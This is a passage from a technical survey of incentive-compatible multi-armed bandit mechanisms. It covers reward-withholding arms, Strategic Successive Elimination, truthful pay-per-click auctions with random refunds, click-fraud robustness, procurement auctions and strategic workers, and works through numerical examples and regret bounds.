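An arm, like a new contractor, may not know how much it can produce on average. The learner could give such arms a learning phase before the auction, in which it pulls each arm n times and lets it keep the rewards. After n pulls, an arm's estimate of its mean is off by about 1/√n, and an error of that size in the price can cause a loss of up to T/√n over T rounds. The learner also gives up about n rewards per arm during the learning phase. The best length balances these two losses, which are equal when n is T^(2/3). In a game of a million rounds, each arm would get about 10,000 learning pulls, and its remaining error would be about 0.01 per round.

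In Schneider's version with blocks, the arms don't need a separate learning phase. In the opening block, each arm hands over every reward it produces, plus the buffer, so its average report is right even if the arm doesn't know its mean. This strategy is only approximately dominant, since an arm might do slightly better with another one. Schneider leaves open whether any mechanism makes honesty exactly dominant for such arms.

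### When arms can't hand over more than they produce

Both versions above let an arm go into debt. Debt-free reporting rules this out, so an online shop whose clicks lead to a sale 60% of the time can't report 0.6 of a sale after each click.

Schneider adapts the block mechanism by removing the buffer and letting the winner pay unevenly across rounds. The winner hands over its full reward each round until its payments total R·w′, then keeps all later rewards. Honesty is again only an approximately dominant strategy.

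Ben Yahmed and colleagues show why this approach is expensive. Suppose the learner pulls each arm N times at the start, whatever the arm hands over. An arm with mean 0.6 can keep up to 0.6N by withholding everything, so the bonus for honesty must grow in proportion to N. If the learner makes N small to save on bonuses, it may misjudge the price by about 1/√N per round. These are the same two losses as in the learning phase, and they again balance at T^(2/3), so no exploration phase of fixed length can guarantee a better rate.

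### Strategic Successive Elimination

Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce the bonuses by basing how long an arm stays in play on its payments. An arm that withholds rewards then loses pulls as well as its bonus. Their algorithm, Strategic Successive Elimination (S-SE), has two phases.

In the first phase, the learner applies successive elimination to the payments. After each full cycle, when every surviving arm has had n pulls, it drops any arm whose average payment is below the highest average by at least

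2·√(2 ln T / n).

If arms 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example are honest and their averages match their means, arm 3 drops out after about 295 pulls and arm 2 after about 1,842.

In the second phase, the learner pulls only the last survivor and checks its average payment since the phase began. It stops the game if, after m rounds, this average is below both of the following:

- the second-highest average from the end of the first phase;
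- the survivor's own first-phase average minus √(2 ln T / m).

The second limit protects an honest arm from early bad luck. After 100 rounds, arm 1 fails the test only if its average is below 0.37. After about 460 rounds, its limit stays at 0.6, the second-highest average.

The learner pays all bonuses in money at the end of the game. For an eliminated arm k, the bonus is

Ψ_k = 16 ln T / (x̄_(1) − x̄_k) + x_last,

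where x̄_k is the arm's average payment, x̄_(1) is the highest average, and x_last is the arm's final payment. The averages leave out that final payment, so the arm would have no reason to make it unless the learner refunded it. For a survivor that passes every check, the bonus is

Ψ_k = n_k·(x̄_k − x̄_(2)) + x_last,

where n_k is its number of pulls in the whole game, x̄_k is its average payment over all of them, and x̄_(2) is the second-highest average from the first phase. A survivor that fails a check gets no bonus.

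The surviving arm gets a bonus that returns everything it paid above the second-highest average, as in a second-price auction. Withholding a little without failing the check gains the arm nothing, because its bonus shrinks by the same amount. An arm that withholds enough to fail loses the bonus and all later pulls.

### Why withholding shortens an arm's stay

For an arm that is behind, let g be the difference between the highest average and its own average when it is honest. If it withholds s per pull, the difference grows to g + s, and the learner drops it after about 8 ln T / (g + s)² pulls. The table shows the effect for arm 3, which has a mean of 0.3 and g = 0.5, and leaves out the refunded payment.

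| Withheld per pull | Pulls before elimination | Rewards kept | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 0 | 295 | 295 |
| 0.1 | 205 | 20 | 246 | 266 |
| 0.3 | 115 | 35 | 184 | 219 |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound the total from above by

16 ln T · [ s/(g + s)² + 1/(g + s) ].

The derivative of the bracket is −2s/(g + s)³, which is negative for every s above 0, so the bound is highest at s = 0, where it equals the honest arm's bonus. With a fixed exploration phase, the number of pulls would not fall as s rises, and withholding would benefit the arm unless the bonus were much larger.

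### The theorem and a gap in it

Ben Yahmed and colleagues' main theorem is that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every arm, at every point in the game and after any history. If all arms follow it, the learner's regret against μ(2)T, including the bonuses, is at most of order

Σ_(k≥2) ln T / (μ(1) − μ_k) + Σ_(k≥3) ln T / (μ(2) − μ_k),

with the arms numbered from best to worst. The first sum is the usual cost of finding the best arm. The second arises because the learner must also know the second-best mean accurately to set the price. In terms of T and K alone, the bound is of order √(KT log T).

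In the example with 10,000 rounds, the three arms hand over about 7,484 and the learner returns about 2,604 in bonuses. This leaves the learner with about 4,880, so its regret against the benchmark of 6,000 is about 1,120. Over a million rounds, the benchmark grows to 600,000 but the regret rises only to about 1,680. As in the first mechanism, the best arm keeps an amount of order T·(μ(1) − μ(2)). The other arms' bonuses are only of order log T.

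The theorem can fail for an arm that would be ahead if it were honest, because the bonus for finishing behind has no upper limit. Suppose arm 2 hands over 0.6 every time, and arm 1, which always produces 0.8, hands over 0.5999. The learner can't tell which arm gives more in 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 finishes second by 0.0001, and its bonus under the formula is about 1.5 million. If it had been honest, it would have earned about 1,600. The proof does not cover this case because its calculation for withholding arms works only if g is positive, meaning that the arm would also have been behind when honest.

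Arm 1 doesn't see arm 2's payments, so in practice it would have to guess where to stop. But the learner can't promise a bonus larger than everything the arms produce, so it would need to cap the bonus. Near the cap, an arm could withhold a little without losing any of the bonus, so honesty would be only approximately optimal. The √(KT log T) bound has a related problem, because the formula divides by zero if two equally good arms finish with identical averages, and the proof bounds the bonuses only for eliminated arms.

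### When the arms aren't all honest

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also analyse arms that play other strategies, as long as no arm withholds more than M in total. They measure regret against the second-highest effective mean, where an arm's effective mean is the average reward it actually hands over. This regret has the same form as before, except that M replaces any term of the sums that is smaller than M.

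This benchmark falls when the arms withhold. Suppose arm 2 hands over 0.4 instead of 0.6. The learner drops it after about 460 pulls, by which point the arm has withheld only about 92 in total. Regret against the new benchmark is still small, but arm 1 hands over only 0.4 per round, net of its bonus, for the rest of the game, and the learner loses about 0.2 per round. Withholding of order log T can therefore cause a loss proportional to T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues recover the full μ(2)T, up to the usual regret, only if M grows more slowly than log T.

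In a different model, where arms choose their own click-rates to attract clicks, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) prove a regret bound that holds in every equilibrium. There is no such result for S-SE.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested S-SE on six arms over 10,000 rounds, averaging 100 runs. Regret was highest when each arm randomly handed over 100%, 60%, 40%, 10% or none of each reward. It grew logarithmically when all arms were honest. It was even lower when the two best arms were honest and the other four handed over nothing, because the learner eliminated those four sooner. The learner needs honesty only from the two best arms, but it can't identify them in advance.

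The arms also earned more by being honest than by withholding rewards at random. This is weak evidence for the theorem, since random withholding is a poor way to find a profitable lie. An arm that tried to rank just below the top arm would have been a harder test.

### What the learner has to be able to promise

All of these mechanisms depend on the arms trusting the learner to follow its own rules. After the opening round of the first mechanism, the learner knows that arm 1 can produce 0.8 and would gain by charging it 0.79 instead of 0.6. At the end of the game, the learner has no further use for the arms and would gain by skipping the bonuses. An arm that expects either won't report honestly at the start. A public contract or a reputation to protect could solve the problem, but a platform that can change its ranking rules at any time will find it hard to commit to them.

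S-SE requires more trust than the first mechanism. Arm 1 hands over nearly everything it produces during the game and gets about a quarter of it back, but only at the end. The learner would also hurt itself by carrying out its threat to stop the game when arm 1 fails a check, because it has already eliminated every other arm and would receive nothing for the remaining rounds.

The bonuses attract worthless arms. In the example, arm 3 produces about 88 in total and receives a bonus of 295. An arm that never produced anything would still collect about 184, so a seller could profit by entering many such arms. Braverman and colleagues' mechanism avoids this because an arm that reports zero gets no bonus pulls, and a worthless arm would gain nothing from free pulls anyway. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that whether the bonus is money or pulls makes no difference to the regret, because they subtract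 either one from the learner's revenue.

A dominant strategy protects the learner against arms that act alone, but arms can still collude by paying each other. Under the first mechanism, arm 2 loses about 0.04 by reporting 0.4, and arm 1 gains nearly 2,000 from the lower price. Under S-SE, the adaptive mechanism, arm 2 loses about 276 by handing over 0.4, and arm 1 gains about 2,100. Arm 1 therefore has to pay arm 2 a larger bribe under S-SE, but both arms can still profit.

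Finally, the arms' means must stay the same. Schneider calls it "a fair critique" that the learner does most of its learning at the beginning. If arm 2 improves from 0.6 to 0.9 halfway through, the learner keeps pulling arm 1 at the old price and never finds out. If arm 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it can no longer cover the price of 0.6 and stops paying, and neither mechanism has a step that returns to arm 2. S-SE adapts the length of its first phase to the arms, but after that phase it too learns nothing more about the arms it has dropped. A learner that kept testing them would need new incentives for honesty each time, because every test would give the arms another chance to influence the price.

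## Auctions in which arms state their own value

In a pay-per-click auction on a search engine, each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows in advance how often users will click its ad. The advertiser bids an amount per click, and the learner estimates the click rate by showing the ad. Showing advertiser i's ad once is worth v_i·ρ_i on average, where v_i is the value of a click and ρ_i is the click rate. The learner sees the real clicks, so the advertiser can lie only about v_i.

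In the basic model, each advertiser bids once, before the first round, and pays after the last. It wants to maximize the value of its clicks minus its payment. Regret is how much the total value of all clicks, which economists call welfare, falls short of the value of always showing the ad with the highest v_i·ρ_i. Payments don't affect welfare, because they only move money from advertisers to the learner.

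Suppose a click is worth $2 to advertiser 1 and $1 to advertiser 2, and their ads have click rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Showing ad 1 is then worth $0.60 on average, and showing ad 2 is worth $0.50. A learner that knew the click rates could always show ad 1 and charge $0.50/0.3, or about $1.67, per click. This is the lowest bid that would still win for advertiser 1, who therefore has no reason to lie, as in any second-price auction.

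### How a false bid changes what UCB explores

Now suppose the learner has to estimate the click rates with UCB. It multiplies each ad's UCB index by the advertiser's bid and shows the ad with the highest product. For each click, it charges the lowest bid that would have won that round. The table shows the outcome over 10,000 rounds if advertiser 2 is honest and each ad's observed average matches its true click rate.

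| Advertiser 1's bid | Showings of ad 2 | Final price per click | What advertiser 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 520 | about $2.00 | almost nothing |
| $1.80 | 1,230 | about $1.80 | about $530 |

UCB shows ad 2 whenever its product overtakes that of ad 1, so the two products stay close together. This keeps the price close to advertiser 1's own bid, and an honest bid leaves advertiser 1 with almost no profit. If advertiser 1 bids less, the learner shows ad 2 more often, which shrinks ad 2's exploration bonus and lets ad 1 beat ad 2 at a lower price in later rounds. Underbidding reduces welfare by about $71.

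### Prices that depend on unseen clicks

A different payment rule would remove the incentive to lie. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser would get with a bid of x if nothing else changed. By a classical result in auction theory, honest bidding is an advertiser's best strategy only if C never falls as x rises and an advertiser that bids b pays

b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

This assumes that an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing. The difficulty is that the learner needs to know how many clicks the advertiser would have got with every lower bid, as Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) point out in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*.

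In a simple example, an auction has two rounds, and users click on ad 1 whenever they see it. If advertiser 1 bids more than $1, it wins both rounds. If it bids between $0.50 and $1, the learner shows ad 2 in round 1, then shows ad 1 in round 2 only if the first user didn't click on ad 2. If it bids below $0.50, it wins neither round. For a bid of $2, the formula gives a payment of $1.50 if the user in round 1 would have ignored ad 2, and $2.00 if the user would have clicked on it. But that user saw ad 1, so the learner can't determine which payment is right.

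The same argument applies whenever a bid decides which ad the learner shows in a round and the click in that round can affect later choices. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that the learner in a truthful mechanism must ignore the bids in every round whose outcome it will use later. They call such a rule exploration-separated. An advertiser who raises its bid must also never lose a round it would have won with the lower bid. With two advertisers, a rule allows truthful payments exactly when it meets both conditions.

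The theorem covers deterministic rules whose choices don't change when all bids are multiplied by the same number, and under which bidding honestly is best for every possible pattern of clicks. With more than two advertisers, exploration separation follows only if we also assume that changing one advertiser's bid can't move a round between two others.

UCB and successive elimination fail the test because they would use the bids to decide which ads to keep exploring. Explore-then-commit passes, and in Babaioff and colleagues' version advertisers pay nothing during exploration. The ad with the highest product of bid and observed clicks then wins all remaining rounds, at a price per click equal to the second-highest product divided by the winner's clicks during exploration. With the two advertisers above and a million rounds, each ad gets about 15,100 free showings. Ad 1 receives about 4,530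 clicks and ad 2 about 7,550, so advertiser 1 wins and pays 7,550/4,530, or about $1.67, per click.

The exploration rounds must be free because the payment formula gives a price of zero for clicks that an advertiser would have received with any bid. *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (Devanur and Kakade, 2009) notes that advertisers might try to bid only during free rounds, and suggests choosing those rounds at random. It also identifies an earlier bandit auction that was wrongly claimed to be truthful. The only payments that would have made that auction truthful depended on clicks the learner never observed.

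### Why regret rises to order T^(2/3)

An exploration plan that ignores the bids has to work for every possible set of bids. Suppose two ads each have a click rate of 1/2, but one advertiser bids $2 per click and the other $1. Each exploration round that shows the lower bidder's ad loses $0.50 on average. A learner that could use the bids would soon stop exploring that ad.

Now suppose the bids are equal and one click rate is higher by T^(−1/3). Detecting this difference takes on the order of T^(2/3) exploration rounds. With fewer, the learner picks the wrong ad in a constant share of rounds and loses T^(−1/3) each time, or T^(2/3) in total. Since it must explore equally often in both cases, its regret is of order T^(2/3) in at least one of them. UCB avoids this by exploring heavily only when the bids make the two ads almost equally valuable, so each mistake adds little regret.

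For K advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for exploration-separated rules, and their explore-then-commit mechanism matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Choosing at random among such rules doesn't improve the rate. When one ad is far ahead, UCB's regret is logarithmic, but an exploration-separated rule with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) still has regret close to T^(2/3).

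Devanur and Kakade find the same rate for revenue. They measure regret against the second-highest value of v_i·ρ_i in each round, which is what a second-price auction would earn if the learner knew the click rates. Their lower bound holds for two advertisers even if the learner can delay all payments until the end, and even if the auction is allowed to make honesty suboptimal for a small share of click patterns. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6), compared with the usual √T, the "price of truthfulness"; it equals 10 over a million rounds.

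### Truthfulness through random refunds

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, recover regret of order √T, up to logarithms, by letting the payments be right only on average. The integral in the payment formula equals b times the average number of clicks at a random bid below b. The learner can't replay the auction with a lower bid, but it can occasionally lower the bid before the auction starts:

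1. For each advertiser separately, it keeps the bid with probability 1 − q. With probability q, it multiplies the bid by U^(1/(1−q)), where U is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It runs the bandit algorithm once, with these modified bids.
3. It charges every advertiser its original bid for each click.
4. If it lowered an advertiser's bid, it refunds that advertiser's charge multiplied by 1/q.

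The factor 1/q makes up for how rarely the refund is given, so the average payment matches the formula. The exponent is needed because lowering some bids also changes how many clicks an advertiser can expect at each bid. Honest advertisers never pay more than their clicks are worth to them.

Payments under this method vary extremely. Babaioff and colleagues set q = 1/T, so with a million rounds each advertiser has a one-in-a-million chance of a refund. Otherwise it pays its full bid and makes no profit. Advertiser 1 would normally pay about $600,000 for 300,000 clicks, and its refund could be as high as $600 billion. Setting q = 1/√T would still keep the regret near order √T, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a refund of up to $600 million. In either case, the learner may lose money overall, and honesty is the best strategy only for advertisers who care only about their average profit. Wilkens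 and Sivan later proved that no general method of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off between welfare and the size of the payments.

With UCB, bidding honestly is an advertiser's best strategy only on average over both the clicks and the refunds. For example, suppose the first of two users would click on neither ad and the second would click on both. An advertiser that knew this might lower its bid to lose the first round and win the second.

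Babaioff and colleagues therefore design another algorithm, NewCB, under which bidding honestly is best whatever the clicks are. It is a version of successive elimination in which a surviving ad takes over a dropped ad's rounds, but the learner ignores the clicks from those rounds, so an ad's click data don't depend on anyone's bid as long as the ad survives. The algorithm is deterministic, and only the payments need randomness.

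### When someone also fakes clicks

An advertiser that bids truthfully can still use bots to click on its own ad. Explore-then-commit is particularly easy to attack, because an adversary that falsifies clicks throughout the exploration phase can make the learner choose the wrong ad in every later round. The usual defence is to keep exploring and revising the estimates, but ordinary adaptive exploration lets bids influence what the learner explores.

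The mechanism in *Bridging Truthfulness and Corruption-Robustness in Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, a 2020 workshop paper by Abernethy, Kumar and colleagues, spreads exploration over the whole game. In each round, the learner explores with probability about K·ln T / T^(1/3), showing a random ad for free. It records the result in one of several layers, as in Lykouris and colleagues' layered elimination. If a slower layer's estimate of a click rate contradicts a faster layer's, the learner resets the faster one.

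In all other rounds, the learner runs a second-price auction, weighting each bid by the lowest upper confidence bound on that ad's click rate across all layers. The weights come only from exploration rounds, so honest bidding remains a dominant strategy.

If an adversary falsifies C rounds without knowing in advance which ones the learner will use to explore, the regret in both welfare and revenue is at most of order

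K·T^(2/3) + √(T·max{C, T^(1/3)}),

up to logarithms. The first T^(1/3) falsified rounds, or 100 in a million, don't change the order of the bound. If one ad is clearly the best, the welfare bound also grows more slowly with C. The revenue bound doesn't improve in this way, because errors in the click rates can still make the price too low when the right ad wins.

With two advertisers and a million rounds, the mechanism gives away about 28% of the rounds to explore. With ten advertisers and the same number of rounds, the formula for the exploration probability exceeds 1, so the guarantee is useful only in longer games. The mechanism also limits the damage from fake clicks, but the advertiser behind them may still profit.

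Abernethy and colleagues extend the bounds to advertisers that are still learning what a click is worth to them, provided their bids stay close enough to their true values. Free exploration helps these advertisers too, because they need clicks to learn.

### Prices frozen after exploration

In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) consider a buyer, such as a grid operator buying reserve power, who chooses among K suppliers. Each supplier states its cost once, and the buyer learns how much each supplier's service is worth in each of g contexts, such as weather conditions. The best choice has the highest value minus cost, and the buyer can also choose no supplier.

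For this problem too, explore-then-commit is exactly truthful and has regret of order T^(2/3) when K and g are constants. Chen and colleagues also warn that a recent auction for choosing among language-model providers lets bids affect which providers the learner explores. The proof for that auction therefore doesn't establish exact truthfulness.

Their alternative, frozen-payment UCB, separates the data used for prices from the data used for choices:

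1. For about √(KgT) rounds, the buyer explores without looking at the stated costs and pays each chosen supplier 1, the highest possible cost.
2. It uses these rounds to estimate the highest cost at which each supplier would still be the best choice in each context. These estimates become fixed prices.
3. In the remaining rounds, it chooses suppliers with UCB and keeps learning from the results, but pays the fixed prices.

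A supplier can't change its own price, but it can influence how often the buyer chooses it. Suppose that, with one context, supplier 1 provides a value of 0.8 at a cost of 0.58, and supplier 2 provides 0.6 at a cost of 0.4. The correct price for supplier 1 is 0.8 − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Over a million rounds, the buyer explores about 1,400 times. If each result is either 0 or 1, the price then has a random error of about 0.02. If the price came out at 0.57, an honest supplier 1 would lose 0.01 almost every time the buyer chose it, or nearly 10,000 in total, so it would do better to overstate its cost and avoid being chosen.

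With M exploration rounds, the price error is of order 1/√M, so a supplier can gain on the order of T/√M over T rounds. When M is of order √T, the total gain from lying is at most of order T^(3/4), or T^(−1/4) per round, up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 in total and 0.03 per round. The bound also requires that, when the supplier is honest, the best choice in every context leads the next best by at least order T^(−3/8), because UCB might otherwise make too many mistakes.

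If the suppliers are honest, the buyer's regret is of order √(KgT), up to logarithmic factors. But honesty is only approximately optimal for the suppliers, so a supplier may still gain slightly by lying, and the regret bound doesn't cover suppliers that do.

Chen and colleagues simulated three suppliers and three contexts. Over a million rounds with honest suppliers, frozen-payment UCB had a regret of 528, compared with 5,235 for explore-then-commit. When they searched for profitable lies, frozen-payment UCB's regret was 531. Over 50,000 rounds, lies raised its regret from 370 to about 805 (with a standard error of 324), above explore-then-commit's 712. The search considered only stated costs spaced 0.1 apart, and the buyer's results after the exploration phase contained no noise, so these tests provide little evidence about small lies or noisy markets.

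Learning and honesty still conflict when the prices are frozen. Chen and colleagues prove that if a mechanism of this type has regret of order √T, some supplier can gain at least order T^(3/4) by lying, up to logarithms. The sum of the regret and the gain from lying must be at least order T^(2/3). Explore-then-commit achieves this bound, and suppliers gain nothing from lying under it.

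## Honest arms among self-interested ones

The mechanisms so far assume that every arm pursues its own interest. In practice, some contractors are honest and pass on everything they produce, but the learner can't tell which ones. An honest best arm can help the learner a great deal, because a self-interested one would hand over only as much as its strongest competitor could.

### An auction for mixed populations

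Honest arms would often fail the second-price mechanism described earlier, because it requires the winner to hand over exactly the second-highest report, w′, in every round. An arm that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0 can't do this by simply passing on its rewards. Braverman and colleagues therefore give a second mechanism that tests averages:

1. The learner pulls every arm B = T^(2/3) times. The arm's average payment is its report.
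2. It tells the arm with the highest report what w′ was, and pulls this arm for nearly all the remaining rounds. After the first B of these, it stops if the arm's average payment falls below w′ − M, where M = 8 ln(KT) / T^(1/3).
3. It gives the other arms B free pulls each, then gives every arm bonus pulls that increase with its report.

An average over B payments is typically off by about 1/√B, or T^(−1/3). The tolerance M is larger than this by a logarithmic factor, so an honest winner almost never fails the test by chance.

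The learner subtracts the tolerance M from each report when it calculates the bonus, so a self-interested arm does best to report its mean plus M, while an honest arm reports roughly its mean. To do this, the self-interested arm must be able to hand over more than it produces in step 1, which debt-free reporting would forbid.

If the self-interested arms play their best strategies, the learner earns at least

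max{μ_s, μ_h}·T − o(T),

where μ_s is the second-highest mean among the self-interested arms and μ_h is the highest mean among the honest ones. If an honest arm wins, the learner receives everything it produces. If a self-interested arm wins, the price is at least μ_s, and it is also at least μ_h − M, up to noise.

The table shows what the learner receives per round in the main phase when there are three arms. M is about 0.17 for a billion rounds and 0.02 for a trillion.

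| Arms | Winner | A billion rounds | A trillion rounds | Guarantee without the o(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Self-interested 0.8 and 0.4, honest 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| Honest 0.8, self-interested 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Honesty helps the learner only when the best arm is honest. An honest runner-up even lowers the price slightly, because it doesn't add M to its report. With a million rounds, M is about 1.2, so the test is meaningless.

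In the 2019 version of their paper, Braverman and colleagues extend their equilibrium guarantee, the second-highest mean among all the arms, to mixes of honest and self-interested arms. In the last row of the table, this guarantee would be 0.6 instead of 0.8, but it doesn't require the arms to play one particular strategy.

### What one honest arm guarantees without an auction

A simpler way for the learner to get about the best honest arm's mean per round is to use any algorithm that has low regret against arbitrary offers, such as EXP3. An honest arm with mean μ_h offers a total of about μ_h·T over T rounds, so a learner with regret of at most δ against the best single arm receives at least about μ_h·T − δ. For example, if an honest arm has a mean of 0.6, the other arms can't collude to hold the learner's average much below 0.6 per round.

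This argument doesn't require the other arms to be rational, but the auction does. Suppose a self-interested arm reports 0.9 out of carelessness or spite, wins, and then gives the learner nothing. The learner stops pulling that arm but has no step that returns it to the honest one, so it loses almost all the reward.

An auction that is too strict can fail even when the arms are honest. Esmaeili and colleagues analyse Pure-SP, which pulls the highest-reporting arms in turn and permanently drops an arm the first time it delivers less than w′. If each arm falls below w′ on 1% of its pulls, it lasts 100 pulls on average. In a million-round game, ten such arms would all be dropped within the first few thousand rounds. Testing averages instead of single pulls, as Braverman and colleagues' second mechanism does, would prevent this failure but not the previous one.

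Esmaeili and colleagues therefore look for algorithms that give self-interested arms a reason to perform well and still earn at least the best honest mean when arms behave irrationally.

### Effort that the learner gets to keep

In this model, a worker with mean μ_i produces a random reward between 0 and 1 when pulled, then decides how much to deliver. It can absorb some or all of the reward by doing sloppy work, or raise the reward through extra effort, up to a personal peak P_i. Its utility is its number of pulls minus its total effort, with absorbed reward counted as negative effort, so each pull is worth 1 + μ_i minus the average amount delivered. A worker with a mean of 0.5 and a peak of 0.9 gets an average utility of 0.6 per pull if it always delivers its peak, 1 if it delivers the reward unchanged, and 1.5 if it absorbs everything. Honest workers may add effort but never absorb any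 reward.

A raised reward here means that the learner receives better work, so a learner who hires workers wants to reward the extra effort. In the budget model of Feng and colleagues, the increase is fake, and the learner wants it to have as little effect as possible.

The difference also affects how precise the analysis has to be. Suppose a worker with a mean of 0.3 competes with an honest one whose mean is 0.6, and the weaker worker gets 500,000 pulls. To match the honest worker, it would have to add 150,000 in effort. Feng and colleagues' bound for UCB implies only that it added at least 50,000, for an average delivery of 0.4. In the budget model, this factor of three only changes a constant in the regret, but here it would reduce the learner's guaranteed reward by a third.

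### The three properties

Esmaeili and colleagues identify three properties that an algorithm should have, and abbreviate the class of algorithms that have them all as SAMF.

Under a **sharply adaptive** learner, if an arm i other than the best honest arm gets at least αT pulls on average, for a constant α > 0, then its expected total effort is at least α(μ_h − μ_i)T − o(T), whatever strategies the arms use. Any arm with a substantial share of the pulls must therefore deliver at least about μ_h on average.

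For UCB, consider the last time the learner pulls arm i, after n earlier pulls. Arm i then has the highest index. The honest arm's index is at least μ_h throughout the game with high probability, so arm i's average delivery plus its bonus √(2 ln T / n) is also at least μ_h. Its first n deliveries thus total at least μ_h·n − √(2n ln T). Adding this up over all K arms, the learner receives at least

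μ_h·T − √(2KT ln T) − K.

With three arms, a million rounds and μ_h = 0.6, this is about 591,000 out of 600,000. A worker can perform well early and slack off later, but only by using up the extra reward it has already delivered.

The ε-greedy learner explores at random to estimate the honest arm's mean. Esmaeili and colleagues set the exploration probability to 32(K ln T / T)^(1/3), and the learner's losses then grow more slowly than T. With three arms and a million rounds, however, this formula exceeds 1, so the guarantee is useful only in longer games.

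Explore-then-commit and successive elimination are not sharply adaptive. A worker can deliver 0.9 until the learner has dropped its rivals, then deliver nothing.

An algorithm is **monotonic** if no other arm gets more pulls when one arm switches to always delivering its peak. The proof for UCB compares two copies of the game and shows that the switch can only delay the other arms' pulls. The proof that lump-sum inflation is dominant uses the same comparison.

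Esmaeili and colleagues say that ε-greedy is monotonic too, but with three arms it may not be. Suppose arm 1 can deliver at most 0.6. Arm 2 delivers 0.5 on its first pull, arm 3 delivers 0.4, and both deliver 1 from then on. If arm 1 always delivers 0.3, the learner soon returns to arm 2 and mostly stays there. If arm 1 always delivers 0.6 instead, the learner stays with it until random exploration picks another arm. Half the time this is arm 3, which then gets most of the pulls, so arm 1's extra effort has helped arm 3. The results below for a known top level still hold, because they use monotonicity only for arms that can reach that level, and no rival can overtake an arm that always delivers it.

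A learner is **fair among the top arms** if it gives equal numbers of pulls to the arms that always deliver the highest reward seen in the game, up to a difference that grows more slowly than T. Under UCB, these arms' pull counts never differ by more than one, because the arm with fewer pulls has the larger bonus. The ε-greedy learner breaks ties at random.

### Why the best workers perform at their peak

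Suppose everyone knows the highest peak, P(1), and at least two workers can reach it. Esmaeili and colleagues give the example of Uber, where many drivers can earn five stars. Under a SAMF algorithm, it is then an approximate equilibrium for all the workers who can reach P(1) to deliver it every time, whatever the weaker workers do. The learner then earns P(1)·T − o(T) over T rounds.

If two workers each have a mean of 0.5 and a peak of 0.9, each gets 500,000 of a million pulls and keeps 0.6 per pull, or 300,000 in total. If one delivers 0.89 instead, UCB pulls that worker only about 114,000 times, and the worker keeps about 70,000.

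Delivering peak performance is not a dominant strategy, though. If the only rival always delivers 0.3, a worker with a mean of 0.5 can win nearly all the pulls without extra effort and keep 1 on each. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that no low-regret algorithm can make peak performance dominant.

Bad equilibria are also possible, but having enough top workers rules them out. Suppose the workers deliver clearly less than P(1) in some fixed share of the rounds, called slack rounds. With k top workers, at least one gets no more than 1/k of the slack rounds and keeps at most 1.5 in each. If that worker switches to always delivering 0.9, a sharply adaptive and monotonic algorithm gives it nearly all the slack rounds, and it keeps 0.6 in each. Switching is therefore profitable if 1.5/k is less than 0.6, which is true for three or more top workers. Esmaeili and colleagues' simpler condition, k >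 2/(1 + μ_i − P(1)), requires at least four.

These results assume that a worker delivering its peak still gains from each pull. If each unit of effort costs 3 instead of 1, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.9 costs 1.2 per pull, which is more than the pull is worth. Workers would then stop at a lower level that they can sustain, but even this may not be an equilibrium, because under ε-greedy a worker could occasionally exceed that level, break the tie and take most of its rival's pulls.

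### When nobody knows the highest peak

If the highest peak is unknown, Esmaeili and colleagues combine a SAMF algorithm such as UCB with a second-price step:

1. The learner pulls each arm once. The amount the arm delivers is its report.
2. It tells all arms the second-highest report, m′.
3. It runs UCB for nearly all the remaining rounds, ignoring the rewards from step 1. If an arm that reported m′ or less ever delivers more than m′, the learner blocks it permanently.
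4. It gives each arm a number of final pulls equal to its average delivery in step 3 times (ln T)^(3+ρ), for a small constant ρ > 0.

In equilibrium, every arm reports its peak. If one arm's peak is higher than all the others, that arm then delivers m′ + 1/ln T, and the others deliver their peaks. The learner earns at least P(2)·T − o(T), where P(2) is the second-highest peak.

The final pulls give the weaker arms a reason to perform well even though they can't win. The best arm leads by only 1/ln T, so UCB may still pull the runner-up on the order of (ln T)³ times in step 3. The final pulls must outnumber these, so the exponent is greater than 3.

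The blocking rule prevents the best arm from underreporting its peak to reduce the amount it must deliver. Suppose three arms all have a mean of 0.1, and their peaks are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. If arm 1 reports its peak honestly, it has to deliver slightly more than 0.8 and keeps about 0.3 per pull. If it reports 0.1 instead, m′ drops to 0.3 and arm 2 delivers only a little more than that. Without the blocking rule, arm 1 could then win by delivering 0.4 and keep 0.7 per pull.

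The mechanism still earns at least μ_h·T − o(T) under any strategies, but only if the honest arms deliver their peaks in step 1. An honest worker doing its usual work might deliver 0.4 on the first pull. If m′ is 0.6, the learner blocks the worker as soon as it delivers 0.7.

### If arms can see each other, or none is honest

The guarantee of μ_h holds no matter what the arms observe, because the argument for UCB depends only on the honest arm's rewards. The equilibrium results require blind observation, where each arm sees only its own history. Otherwise, rivals could react when a worker switches to its peak, and the proof that the algorithm is monotonic would fail.

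For example, suppose four workers have means of 0.5 and peaks of 0.9, and the best honest worker has a mean of 0.3. If all four deliver slightly more than 0.3 and share the pulls, each keeps about 0.3 per round. A worker that switches to delivering 0.9 can take nearly all the pulls and keep 0.6 per round, but if its rivals immediately match it, it keeps only 0.15. The threat of being matched could hold the learner to about 0.3 per round instead of 0.9. Esmaeili and colleagues don't establish whether UCB has such an equilibrium. UCB's long memory might stop the rivals from catching up fast enough.

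Hiding the platform's choices may not prevent such threats if the workers can talk to each other, as the arms do in the message-based cartel of Ben Yahmed and colleagues.

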